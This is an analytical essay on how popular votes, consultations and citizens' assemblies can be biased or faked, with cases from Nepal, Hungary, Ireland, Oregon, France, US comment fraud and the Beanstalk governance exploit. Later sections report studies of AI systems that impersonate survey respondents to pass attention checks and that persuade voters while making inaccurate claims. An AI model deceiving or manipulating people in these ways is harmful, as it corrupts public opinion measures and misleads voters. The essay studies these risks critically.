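They met on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, on a server called Youth Against Corruption run by the non-profit group Hami Nepal. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* puts the server's membership at more than 100,000, and The Independent puts it at more than 145,000. Al Jazeera's *'More egalitarian'* describes an hours-long debate with more than 10,000 participants, including many Nepalis abroad, and about 6,000 more people watching on YouTube.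 A participant told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening, and that anyone who raised a hand got a chance to speak while polls ran alongside.

The participants chose Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice known for opposing corruption. In the deciding poll, 7,713 people voted, about one in every 4,000 people in Nepal. Moderators closed the poll once Karki had passed 50 percent, according to CryptoRank, whose account draws on the South China Morning Post. Some participants questioned whether there had been enough votes and moderators.

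Anyone who could get into the server could vote. Opening a Discord account does not require proof of citizenship or identity, and news reports do not describe any further check by the organisers. One person could have voted from several accounts, and foreigners could have voted too. There is no evidence that this changed the result, but nobody could have ruled it out. The poll appears to have run on ordinary chat software, as news reports do not describe AI tools running the debate or counting the votes.

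The 7,713 votes came from people with an internet connection, an interest in the protests and time to spend on Discord that week, not from a random sample. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of only about one percentage point either way, but that figure doesn't account for who chose to take part. More votes from the same kind of people would have made the result look more precise without making it more representative.

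The moderators also influenced the choice of candidates. Many participants favoured Balendra Shah, then mayor of Kathmandu, but the moderators could not reach him during the debate. He later endorsed Karki.

The army had a role that reports of Nepal electing its prime minister on Discord leave out. Its chiefs had asked the organisers to propose a nominee, CryptoRank reports. After the poll, the organisers took Karki's name to military leaders, and the president appointed her on 12 September, three days after Oli's resignation, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal's 1st female prime minister in power* (2025). The poll had no legal force. It mattered because the generals and the president accepted the result, which they could have ignored if they disliked the nominee. *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost*, by the legal scholar Sarthak Gupta, considers the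 constitutional drawbacks of this process.

The choice worked out reasonably well for Karki's job of leading Nepal to an election, which took place on 5 March 2026. Shah's party, founded only in 2022, won nearly two thirds of the seats, according to IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026), and he took office on 27 March. If the Discord voters had chosen badly, the whole electorate could have corrected it within six months, whereas British voters had no comparably quick way to reconsider Brexit.

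The new government soon faced protests, including from young voters, as Pattnaik reported in July in *Why Nepal's Gen Z Is Turning Against PM Balen Shah* (2026). By September, injured protesters and families of the dead were complaining that the state had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026). These complaints are about an elected government with a large majority, so they are weak evidence about whether the Discord poll was a good way to choose its predecessor.

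### A consultation with the answer built in

Hungary's government held its Voks 2025 consultation from 14 April to 20 June 2025. The ballot asked respondents whether they supported Ukraine's accession to the EU, and they could answer only "yes" or "no". The government opposed accession and had campaigned on the issue for months, including on billboards across the country, according to Ukrinform's *Hungary announces results of Orbán's "referendum" on Ukraine's EU accession*.

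Six days after voting ended, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced on arriving at an EU summit that 2,168,431 of 2,284,732 votes, or 95 percent, were against Ukraine's accession to the EU. He said the result gave him a strong mandate, according to Hungary Today's *Referendum Outcome Revealed* (2025). Opposition leader Péter Magyar put participation at only about 600,000. Outsiders could not verify either figure, and the news site Telex found that one person could vote repeatedly online with different email addresses, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hungarian PM claims 95% of citizens oppose Ukraine's EU accession* (2025).

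Duplicate online votes cannot explain the reported margin, though. Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary Defends National Sovereignty as 2.2 Million Vote on Ukraine's EU Accession* reports an official count of 244,564 online votes. Even if every one of them was a forged "no", 94 percent of the paper votes would still be against. The more important problem, which better identity checks would not have fixed, is who replied. Even by the government's count, only about a third of voters took part, and people who disagreed with the government had good reason to throw the ballot away.

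### Who set the question and the date

| | Brexit, 2016 | Nepal, 2025 | Voks 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | Parliament, on the Electoral Commission's advice | Organisers and moderators of the server | The government |
| Who set the timing? | The government, within limits set by Parliament | The moderators, after the army asked for a name | The government |
| Who could vote? | Registered voters | Anyone on the server | Hungarian voters, with doubtful checks on duplicates online |
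| Votes counted | 33.5 million | 7,713 | 2.28 million, by the government's count |
| Who acted on the result? | Successive governments and Parliament | The army and the president | The prime minister |

The British and Hungarian governments each held a vote hoping to strengthen a position they already had, but only the British government lost. It chose the date and sent a leaflet to every home, but it had to accept a question that an independent body had tested. The law also barred it from publishing material on the question in the 28 days before the vote, and its opponents had an officially recognised campaign. These safeguards made the vote hard for the government to control, but they did not settle what "Leave" meant, because the question was fair but incomplete.

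In Nepal, a few volunteers controlled the question, the timing and the count, and no law restrained them. They do not seem to have abused that power, and they let thousands of people watch them use it. But they were acting as unelected intermediaries, and participants had no formal way to appeal a decision to drop a candidate or close a poll.

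## Citizens' assemblies tied to popular votes: Ireland and Oregon

The Brexit assembly met only after the referendum and had no formal link to any decision. Ireland and Oregon have connected similar groups to binding votes. In Ireland, an assembly usually meets before anyone has written the referendum question, and politicians then decide what to do with its recommendations. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a measure already on the ballot and writes a page about it for other voters.

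### From the lottery to the vote

The organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite between 10,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people. They hold a second lottery among those who accept, arranged so that the final group matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender, region and social class. The members question experts and campaigners, then discuss the evidence in small groups with facilitators, who keep the discussion on the subject and give quieter people a chance to speak. Finally, the members settle the wording of their recommendations and vote, usually in secret.

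| Step | Who usually controls it | How it could bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Government or parliament | Leaving out unwelcome options |
| Lottery and balancing | Organisers | People who accept may differ from those who decline |
| Evidence | Organisers and their advisers | Favouring one side's speakers |
| Small groups | Facilitators | Letting confident members dominate |
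| Drafting | Members, with staff and lawyers | Changing the meaning while tidying the text |
| Vote | Organisers | Choosing which options appear on the ballot |
| Follow-up | Government and parliament | Adopting only the convenient recommendations |

Some of these problems reportedly occurred at France's climate convention of 2019–20. According to the blog post *What went wrong with the French Climate Convention*, an environment ministry representative had 50 minutes to address the members, while a think tank that opposed economic growth had five minutes. The tables had no facilitators, so the most vocal members took over some discussions and others turned to their phones.

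A fair lottery can still produce an unusual group. If 45 percent of the public would support a proposal after hearing all the evidence, a purely random group of 99 people would still produce a majority for it about one time in six, and a group of 24 about one time in four. Balancing the group reduces this risk somewhat, but a narrow vote in a small assembly is still weak evidence of what the public would think after the same discussion.

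### Marriage and abortion in Ireland

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, after both houses of parliament have passed a bill with the proposed text. Politicians who want to settle a divisive constitutional question must therefore persuade voters in any case, which may be why they have been willing to consult assemblies first.

The Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. After it recommended same-sex marriage, the government put an amendment to voters. The Citizens' Assembly that considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair, but no politicians. At the time, the constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out nearly all abortions.

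| Subject | Members' vote | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 79% for | 62% for (May 2015) |
| Lower minimum age for presidents | 50% for, 47% against | 27% for (May 2015) |
| Abortion | 87% against keeping the existing provision unchanged | 66% for replacing it (May 2018) |

The abortion assembly also voted, by 64 percent, that abortion should be available for any reason, though many of those members wanted a time limit. A committee of both houses of parliament then considered the recommendations for several months and supported access on request up to 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law it would pass if voters approved the amendment. Irish voters therefore had a fairly specific plan to consider, unlike British voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

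The referendum results do not show that the assemblies changed public opinion. Polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. Voters also rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents on the same day they approved same-sex marriage, so they were not simply following its advice. The assemblies probably had more influence on politicians, by showing them that ordinary people could discuss these subjects calmly and reach a clear conclusion.

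In both successful cases, the members favoured change more than the electorate did. Hearing the evidence may have persuaded them, or people who favoured change may have been more willing to give up their weekends. A lottery that balances age and region does not correct for that kind of self-selection.

### Why the amendments of March 2024 failed

A later assembly on gender equality, also with 99 randomly selected members, sent 45 recommendations to parliament in June 2021. Two concerned the constitution's article on the family, which protected only families based on marriage and referred to a woman's "duties in the home". In early December 2023, the government approved its own wording for two amendments.

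| | What the assembly recommended | What the government proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Protection "not limited to the marital family" | A family founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships" |
| Care | The state must "take reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community | The state "shall strive to support" care that family members give one another |

On 8 March 2024, 68 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 74 percent rejected the care amendment. The citizens' assembly had not written the text they voted on, although the results are sometimes used as evidence against such assemblies.

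One explanation is that the government lost potential supporters by weakening the care proposal. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, a post on a constitutional law blog, argues that the government's wording appeared designed to avoid giving the state an enforceable duty. But Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said he was not sure the assembly's version was stronger, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens' Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment* (2024).

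Some voters seem to have objected to the care text in particular. For its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), Ireland's Electoral Commission interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Among supporters of the centre-left Social Democrats, 31 percent had voted for the family amendment but against the care amendment, compared with 12 percent of all voters. But 54 percent of all voters had rejected both. The family amendment was much closer to the assembly's idea and still lost by more than two to one, so a weak promise on care cannot fully explain the defeats.

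Unclear wording explains more of the "no" vote. In the Electoral Commission survey, 27 percent of those who voted against the family amendment gave vague or unsatisfactory wording as a reason, and 16 percent cited a lack of information. Among those who voted against the care amendment, 25 percent mentioned a lack of clarity or information, and 12 percent mentioned the wording. Only 31 percent of "no" voters on each amendment rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10, compared with nearly half of "yes" voters. The government, not the assembly, chose the term "durable relationships", which the constitution did not define.

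The government also left little time to clear up the confusion. Politicians had considered the recommendations for two and a half years, but the vote came three months after the government approved the wording. That left about six weeks to explain the proposals and persuade people, according to an interview published by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. The communication scholar Jane Suiter called the choice of date hasty in *"No" in referendums on gender equality*. The Irish Times reported in *Broadcasting moratorium should be scrapped for future referendums, commission says* (2024) that the commission later asked for 16 weeks to prepare its information campaigns. A Swiss initiative also takes years, but people can spend them looking for faults in the text because it is fixed from the start, whereas most of the Irish delay came before there was a final text.

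Voters may also have rejected the amendments because they saw no obvious problem for them to solve. As I-CONnect points out, the government could already have done more for carers without changing the constitution, whereas the constitution had directly prevented most abortions. In the exit survey, 17 percent of "no" voters on family and 16 percent on care said they saw no need for change or disagreed with it.

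Distrust of the government seems less important, since only 7 percent of "no" voters in the family referendum and 6 percent in the care referendum mentioned distrust or a protest vote. However, the survey underrepresented "no" voters, probably because they were more likely to refuse an interview. People who distrust the government may well have been the most likely to refuse, so these figures are probably too low. Kenny's *Poll* (2024) reports a separate poll of 1,528 people that also found distrust and a lack of clarity among the reasons for voting "no".

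Finally, only 47 percent of voters in the exit survey knew that there had been an assembly on gender equality. Suiter thinks the assembly received too little attention because the pandemic had forced it to meet online. This may have reduced support for the amendments, but better publicity for the assembly would not have made clear what a durable relationship was.

The evidence therefore points mainly to faults that arose after the assembly finished its work. The assembly's own wording might also have failed, because a firm duty to support care could have worried people about the cost, and some voters were content with the constitution as it was. But the referendum let voters check the intermediaries by rejecting a text that politicians had changed and not explained well.

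### Oregon's page for voters

Oregon's citizens write their own initiatives, so the state cannot hold an assembly before every proposal. Instead, its legislature tried a Citizens' Initiative Review in 2010 and in 2011 set up a permanent commission to run it. The commission chooses which measures to review. Eight of its 11 members are former moderators or panellists.

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes the rules. Each panel has 18 to 24 voters, balanced first by where they live, then by party, voting history and age. They are paid for three to five consecutive days. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. The panellists then write their key findings and the best arguments for and against the measure, in no more than 250 words each. Advocates who testified can read the arguments and comment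 before the panel submits them. The state prints the result in the pamphlet that it mails to every registered voter.

One of the first panels studied Measure 73, an initiative for longer mandatory prison sentences for some sex crimes and repeated drunk driving. Its statement, published with others from 2010 to 2018 (Citizens' Initiative Review, 2021), includes a warning that the measure's definition of explicit material covered sexting. It also gives the expected spending as $238 million over ten years, to come from new taxes or cuts elsewhere. A voter who wanted tougher sentences for sex offenders could easily have missed both points.

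Such a page can also spread the panel's mistakes to its readers, and a campaign that misled the panel would reach voters through a source they trust. The *2010 Oregon Legislative Report on CIR* (2021) studied transcripts of the first two panels and found no gross factual errors in their statements. The equal time and the final check by both sides probably help, since each side has a strong reason to catch the other's mistakes.

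### Better knowledge, uncertain votes

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on what voters learn. It combines experiments on 13 reviews in Oregon and four other states between 2010 and 2018, involving 10,872 registered voters. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly chose which voters would see the panel's statement. All the voters then judged whether claims about the measure were true or false. Scores for each answer ranged from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

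Without the statement, voters chose the correct answer 44 percent of the time. Reading it raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers by about 8. It raised accuracy scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.24. If scores follow a normal curve, this small effect would put the average reader ahead of about 57 percent of people who had not read the statement.

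Readers improved on 12 of the 13 measures, all except Measure 73, the first one reviewed. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, which is encouraging because people often reject facts that do not suit their party. Gastil and colleagues also found that people who read only the panel's statement were right 50 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those who read only the official voter guide. In a comparison using a different set of measures, people who read both were right about 60 percent of the time, against 49 percent for those who read only the guide.

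These results come from people whom researchers had just asked to read the page. More than 40 percent of Oregon voters look for it on their own, according to Gastil and colleagues. If 40 percent read it and each of them gained 10 points, the average for the whole electorate would rise by about 4 points. The true figure may be lower, because the telephone surveys of awareness and use in *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation to the legislature, had response rates of only 9 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2012, and people who answer surveys about politics are probably more likely to read a voter pamphlet.

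There is less evidence about votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which reading one statement changed how people intended to vote. It also reports gains in knowledge, which the larger study did not find for Measure 73. In the actual election, any influence the panels had was too small to decide either result. The panel on Measure 73 opposed it 21 to 3, but it passed with 57 percent of the vote. The other panel that year narrowly supported a measure on medical marijuana dispensaries, but voters rejected it.

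This isn't necessarily a failure, because the page is supposed to inform voters, who may weigh the same facts differently from the panel. But it means Oregon's review offers only modest protection against error, even though the panels seem to work well.

It has also proved fragile. The commission depended entirely on foundations and individual donors, and it lacked the money to hold a statewide review in 2018 or 2020, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020). It is unclear whether a review took place in 2022 or 2024. The law bars donations from companies, unions and political committees, which protects the panels from donors with a stake in the result but excludes many who could afford to give. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission. The commission still existed in law in 2026, but the Oregon Statutes'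 *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires it to determine before each general election whether it has enough money to operate.

Oregon's November 2026 ballot had no initiatives for a panel to review. It was the state's first ballot without initiatives since 1966, and only one of the 88 potential initiatives filed that cycle came close to qualifying, News From The States (2026) reported in July. This is weak evidence against the prediction that AI will quickly flood the ballot with initiatives by making them cheaper to draft. Collecting signatures still seems to be harder than drafting, at least in Oregon.

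### France's promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

The French climate convention is the usual example of a government that asked citizens for advice and then ignored it. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut emissions by 40 percent by 2030 in a socially fair way. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. The convention cost about €6.7 million. Macron had promised to submit the proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, but DW reported that the climate bill that followed contained fewer than half of them.

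How badly the government treated the proposals depends on how one counts. Two years after the convention, European Alternatives, a group that campaigns for citizen participation, counted 18 proposals adopted without changes, 26 not adopted, and the rest adopted in part. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had carried out 20 percent of the recommendations as written and another 51 percent in modified form. They conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume and put some new subjects on the political agenda.

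The large "modified" category makes this hard to judge, because it can include both sensible corrections and changes that defeat a recommendation's purpose. Ireland's care amendment would have counted as a modified recommendation if it had passed. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to act on detailed proposals. The convention therefore did influence policy, but the government decided where.

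In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021), the political scientist Dimitri Courant calls the convention a cautionary tale about a promise the state could not keep. A president cannot oblige a parliament to pass proposals unchanged, and legislators have good reasons to examine a text written by 150 people in seven sessions. The state could more realistically promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal. Elected politicians could still disagree, but they would have to do so openly.

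### Few members, chosen experts and no elections

An Irish assembly includes only 99 of more than three million voters, and the rest have not had the experience that changed the members' minds. The resulting gap in opinion can be large. In British Columbia in 2004, a citizens' assembly backed a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. Almost nine in ten members gave presentations or campaigned to persuade others, according to *Putting the Initiative Back Together* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review. In the referendum, 58 percent of voters supported the new system, just short of the 60 percent required. In a non-binding vote in Canada's Yukon territory in 2025, about 56 percent supported an assembly's proposal for ranked ballots.

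Both proposals won majorities, but public support was far lower than support among the British Columbia members. *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* reports that the French convention also reached a consensus that did not spread to the wider public. AI mediation might eventually let many more people take part in such discussions, though someone would still need to choose the evidence.

That choice is a source of power, as the speaking times in France suggest. *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy*, a study based on observation of the French convention, found that organisers and experts had a significant influence on members but did not take away their freedom to choose. This is reassuring, but it is hard to know what members would have proposed if they had heard from different people. Oregon's equal-time rules address the problem more directly. They work best when a measure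 has two clear sides, and a broad question such as how to cut emissions has many more.

The members also answer to nobody, because the assembly disbands after its final vote and the public cannot remove them if their advice turns out badly. By Madison's standard, such a body is even worse than an assembly that sits for a year. Defenders reply that people who will never stand for election have no donors or party leaders to please. The Swiss citizenship cases partly support the defenders, since the duty to give reasons seems to have protected applicants better than elections did. Citizens' assemblies usually publish their reasons, but no court reviews them.

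This objection matters less in Ireland and Oregon because voters make the final decision. Even Rousseau might have accepted the arrangement, since he allowed deputies to prepare laws as long as the people ratified them. The objection becomes more serious if assemblies gain power of their own. *Putting the Initiative Back Together* proposes giving them that power, because Oregon's panels can only comment on initiatives that organised interests have already put on the ballot. It would let randomly selected assemblies write initiatives or decide which ones voters see, perhaps replacing signature collection.

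This would make it harder to buy a place on the ballot, but it would also give a small group control of the agenda and make its members worth lobbying. Holding the lottery late and keeping the term short would give lobbyists less time to find them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has also divided the work since 2019. One group of 24 citizens serves for 18 months and chooses the subjects, and separate groups, also chosen by lottery, discuss them and write the recommendations.

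## Forged and manufactured opinion in consultations, polls and online votes

A citizens' assembly draws its members from a list of real people, and the organisers meet each of them. Online consultations and polls often accept whoever answers, so their responses are easier to fake. Someone who wants to change the result of a city's poll on a car ban could invent residents or change the minds of real ones. If the city let residents transfer their votes, the attacker could also buy or borrow enough to win.

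An identity check, such as an official login that ties each response to one resident, stops only some of this.

| Attack | Does an identity check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Inventing people who do not exist | Yes, if the check is reliable |
| Sending messages in real people's names without their consent | Only if those people have to confirm the messages themselves |
| Persuading or deceiving real participants | No |
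| Buying or borrowing votes | No, because the votes are real |

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

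Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents per comment, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Marketing firms known as lead generators did the work. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited earnings, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Fake comments also supported the other side. About 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

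An identity check would have stopped the student's comments, because the commenters did not exist. But the industry's 8.5 million comments used the names and details of real people who had not agreed to take part, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. A form that only compared names with addresses could have accepted these comments, so to stop them the commission would have had to make each person log in or confirm the comment.

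Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) points out that the commission's chairman already supported repeal, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. But they made the count useless as a measure of public opinion. This happened before the public had AI systems that could write convincing letters, so fraud on this scale didn't require them.

### The South Coast air-quality vote

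The best-documented recent case comes from Southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and encouraged the sale of electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the advocacy software company CiviClick to generate the emails, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. The Los Angeles Times, which uncovered the story, reported that he did not answer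 questions about who paid for the campaign (republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*).

Nobody knows how many of the emails were forged. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of forgeries could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. But CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4 percent, so many of them could be genuine.

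It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. The agency did not conclude that the comments were AI-generated, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Politicians and journalists who describe the case as 20,000 AI-generated comments go beyond the evidence.

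Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made a "massive difference", but in a sponsored article, where he had reason to exaggerate. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a warning from a federal prosecutor that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so a small influence could have been enough, but we cannot tell which influence mattered.

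The other known cases are similar. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that a campaign using a platform called Speak4 had sent Bay Area air regulators at least ten emails in the names of people who had not consented, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. Across the three cases, officials and reporters have confirmed only about 15 forged messages. The number may be far larger, since nobody has investigated these campaigns as thoroughly as New York investigated the 2017 comments.

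### A law against fake participation

California responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed into law on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version because they thought it created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The final law protects honest users better, but the objection about fraud still has some force. If CiviClick's denial is true, a ban on using AI to fake participation would not have covered the South Coast emails even if all of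 them were forged. The law also lets agencies use AI detection tools, but these can at best show how somebody produced a text, and the agency needs to know whether the named person agreed to send it.

A British service called Objector scans planning applications near a resident's home and writes objection letters on the resident's behalf. The objections come from real people who want to object, but councils can no longer judge how strongly residents feel by the effort they put into writing. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public comment relies on this effort. The effort is another obstacle that filtered comments, though nobody designed it to.

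Stricter checks also keep some honest people away. The planner Kelly Hickler told the magazine that fear of data leaks can discourage people from commenting, and suggested asking only for a postal code. Commenters could make up a postal code as easily as they could give their own.

### Comments as votes and comments as reasons

Officials can read consultation comments for facts and arguments instead of counting them, in which case a thousand copies of one letter should matter no more than the original. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, suggests that agencies often read comments this way. Commenters usually discuss specific provisions, and about a third of the time they contribute specialised knowledge. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11 to 26 percent of cases.

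This is good evidence that low-quality comments do not swamp most consultations. But an average over thousands of rules can hide a few that attract a paid campaign. Forged comments can also contain false claims, and an agency that uses AI to summarise the comments it receives gives attackers another system to tamper with.

AI may distort the consultation record even when nobody cheats. *DOCKET* asked language models how they would change proposed rules and compared their answers with comments from real people and organisations. The models mostly made the same points as governments and industry, and rarely those made by labour unions, advocacy groups or individuals. Assigning the models personas did not change this. If tenants and patients let such a model decide what their comments should say, an agency could learn less about their needs even if it receives more comments from them.

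### Survey respondents that are not people

An opinion poll's result depends on how many people give each answer, so fake responses can change it. Many polling companies recruit respondents online and try to catch bots with attention checks, which are questions that a careful reader can easily answer. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that answered as an invented person and passed 99.8 percent of attention checks. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

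The number of fake responses needed is so small because the polls were close. If a candidate leads by one percentage point in a poll of 1,500 people, the lead is 15 people, and 16 fake responses reverse it. A careful reader would already have called that poll a tie, but clearer results are also cheap to reverse. If 1,500 residents answered the Monday poll and 56 percent supported the car ban, the lead would be 180 people, and the 181 fake responses needed to reverse it would cost about nine dollars.

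Westwood's experiment shows that an AI system can pass the usual checks, but not how many respondents in real polls are fake. Some people may use AI to complete surveys just for the payment. Inviting a random sample from an official register makes it much harder to add invented people, though those invited can still let an AI answer for them.

### Changing real people's minds

Even a perfect identity check cannot stop someone from trying to change what real participants think. This is manipulation only if it involves deception, because campaigns are supposed to persuade people.

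*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. The researchers measured agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The average version of the AI shifted agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

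Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising messages added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, whereas *The AI Democracy Dilemma* predicts that messages tailored to each voter will be vastly more effective than broadcast ones. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence helped much more than personalisation, and the models that made the most factual claims tended to persuade best.

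The researchers rated 81 percent of those claims as accurate overall, but 29.7 percent were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16 percent in an average one. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how conversations with AI models affected voters during election campaigns. In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.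 In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The same researchers also tested a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, and again found large effects. Americans had heard about Trump and Harris for years, so an AI could probably tell them little that was new. People often know much less about the subjects of popular votes, which may make them easier to influence.

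Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

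People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied. This makes it less likely that voters will recognize a dishonest chatbot on their own.

### From an experiment to a campaign

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

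A campaign also has to reach people. Suppose, generously, that a 10-point shift in agreement means that 10 out of every 100 people who have the conversation change their vote. A campaign that talks to 4 percent of voters would then move the result by 0.4 percentage points. To reverse the result of the Brexit referendum, a campaign would have needed to talk to about 19 percent of voters, more than six million people, just before the vote. If the conversations had taken place ten months earlier and only 15 percent of the effect remained, talking to every voter would not have been enough.

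The conversations in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants had signed up for a paid study. Few people are likely to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot. The participants also heard only one side. In a contested campaign, opponents would reply, perhaps with an equally persuasive AI, and the effects would partly cancel out.

They would not cancel if one side had far more money, or if the AI's supplier let it argue for only one side. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a developer may have greater reach than any campaign. If one widely used model gave a slanted account of a ballot measure, its users could make the same error, which a large turnout would not correct.

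Delay offers some protection because the effects fade, but a campaign can wait until the final week to hold its conversations. Winning two votes held months apart, as the council's rules required for the car ban, is harder because the persuasion has to last or be repeated.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on how to run it, and those who had deposited more money got more votes. Each proposal was software that ran automatically if the proposal passed. An emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal one day after someone submitted it.

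In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans. These loans require no security because the borrower takes out and repays the money in a single transaction, which the network cancels entirely if the borrower cannot repay. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to gain more than two thirds of the votes, then passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

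The votes were valid under Beanstalk's rules. Checking identities might have deterred the attacker, but it would not have made the votes ineligible. A larger required majority would not have helped much either. If the other users have deposits worth H, and a proposal needs a share q of the votes, the attacker has to borrow

B = qH/(1 − q).

If H is $100 million, the attacker needs $200 million for a two-thirds majority and $400 million for 80 percent. At a loan fee of 0.1 percent, the higher threshold adds only $200,000 to the cost of the attack. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for larger majorities assumes that someone who needs more votes has to win over more people, which is not true if votes can be rented.

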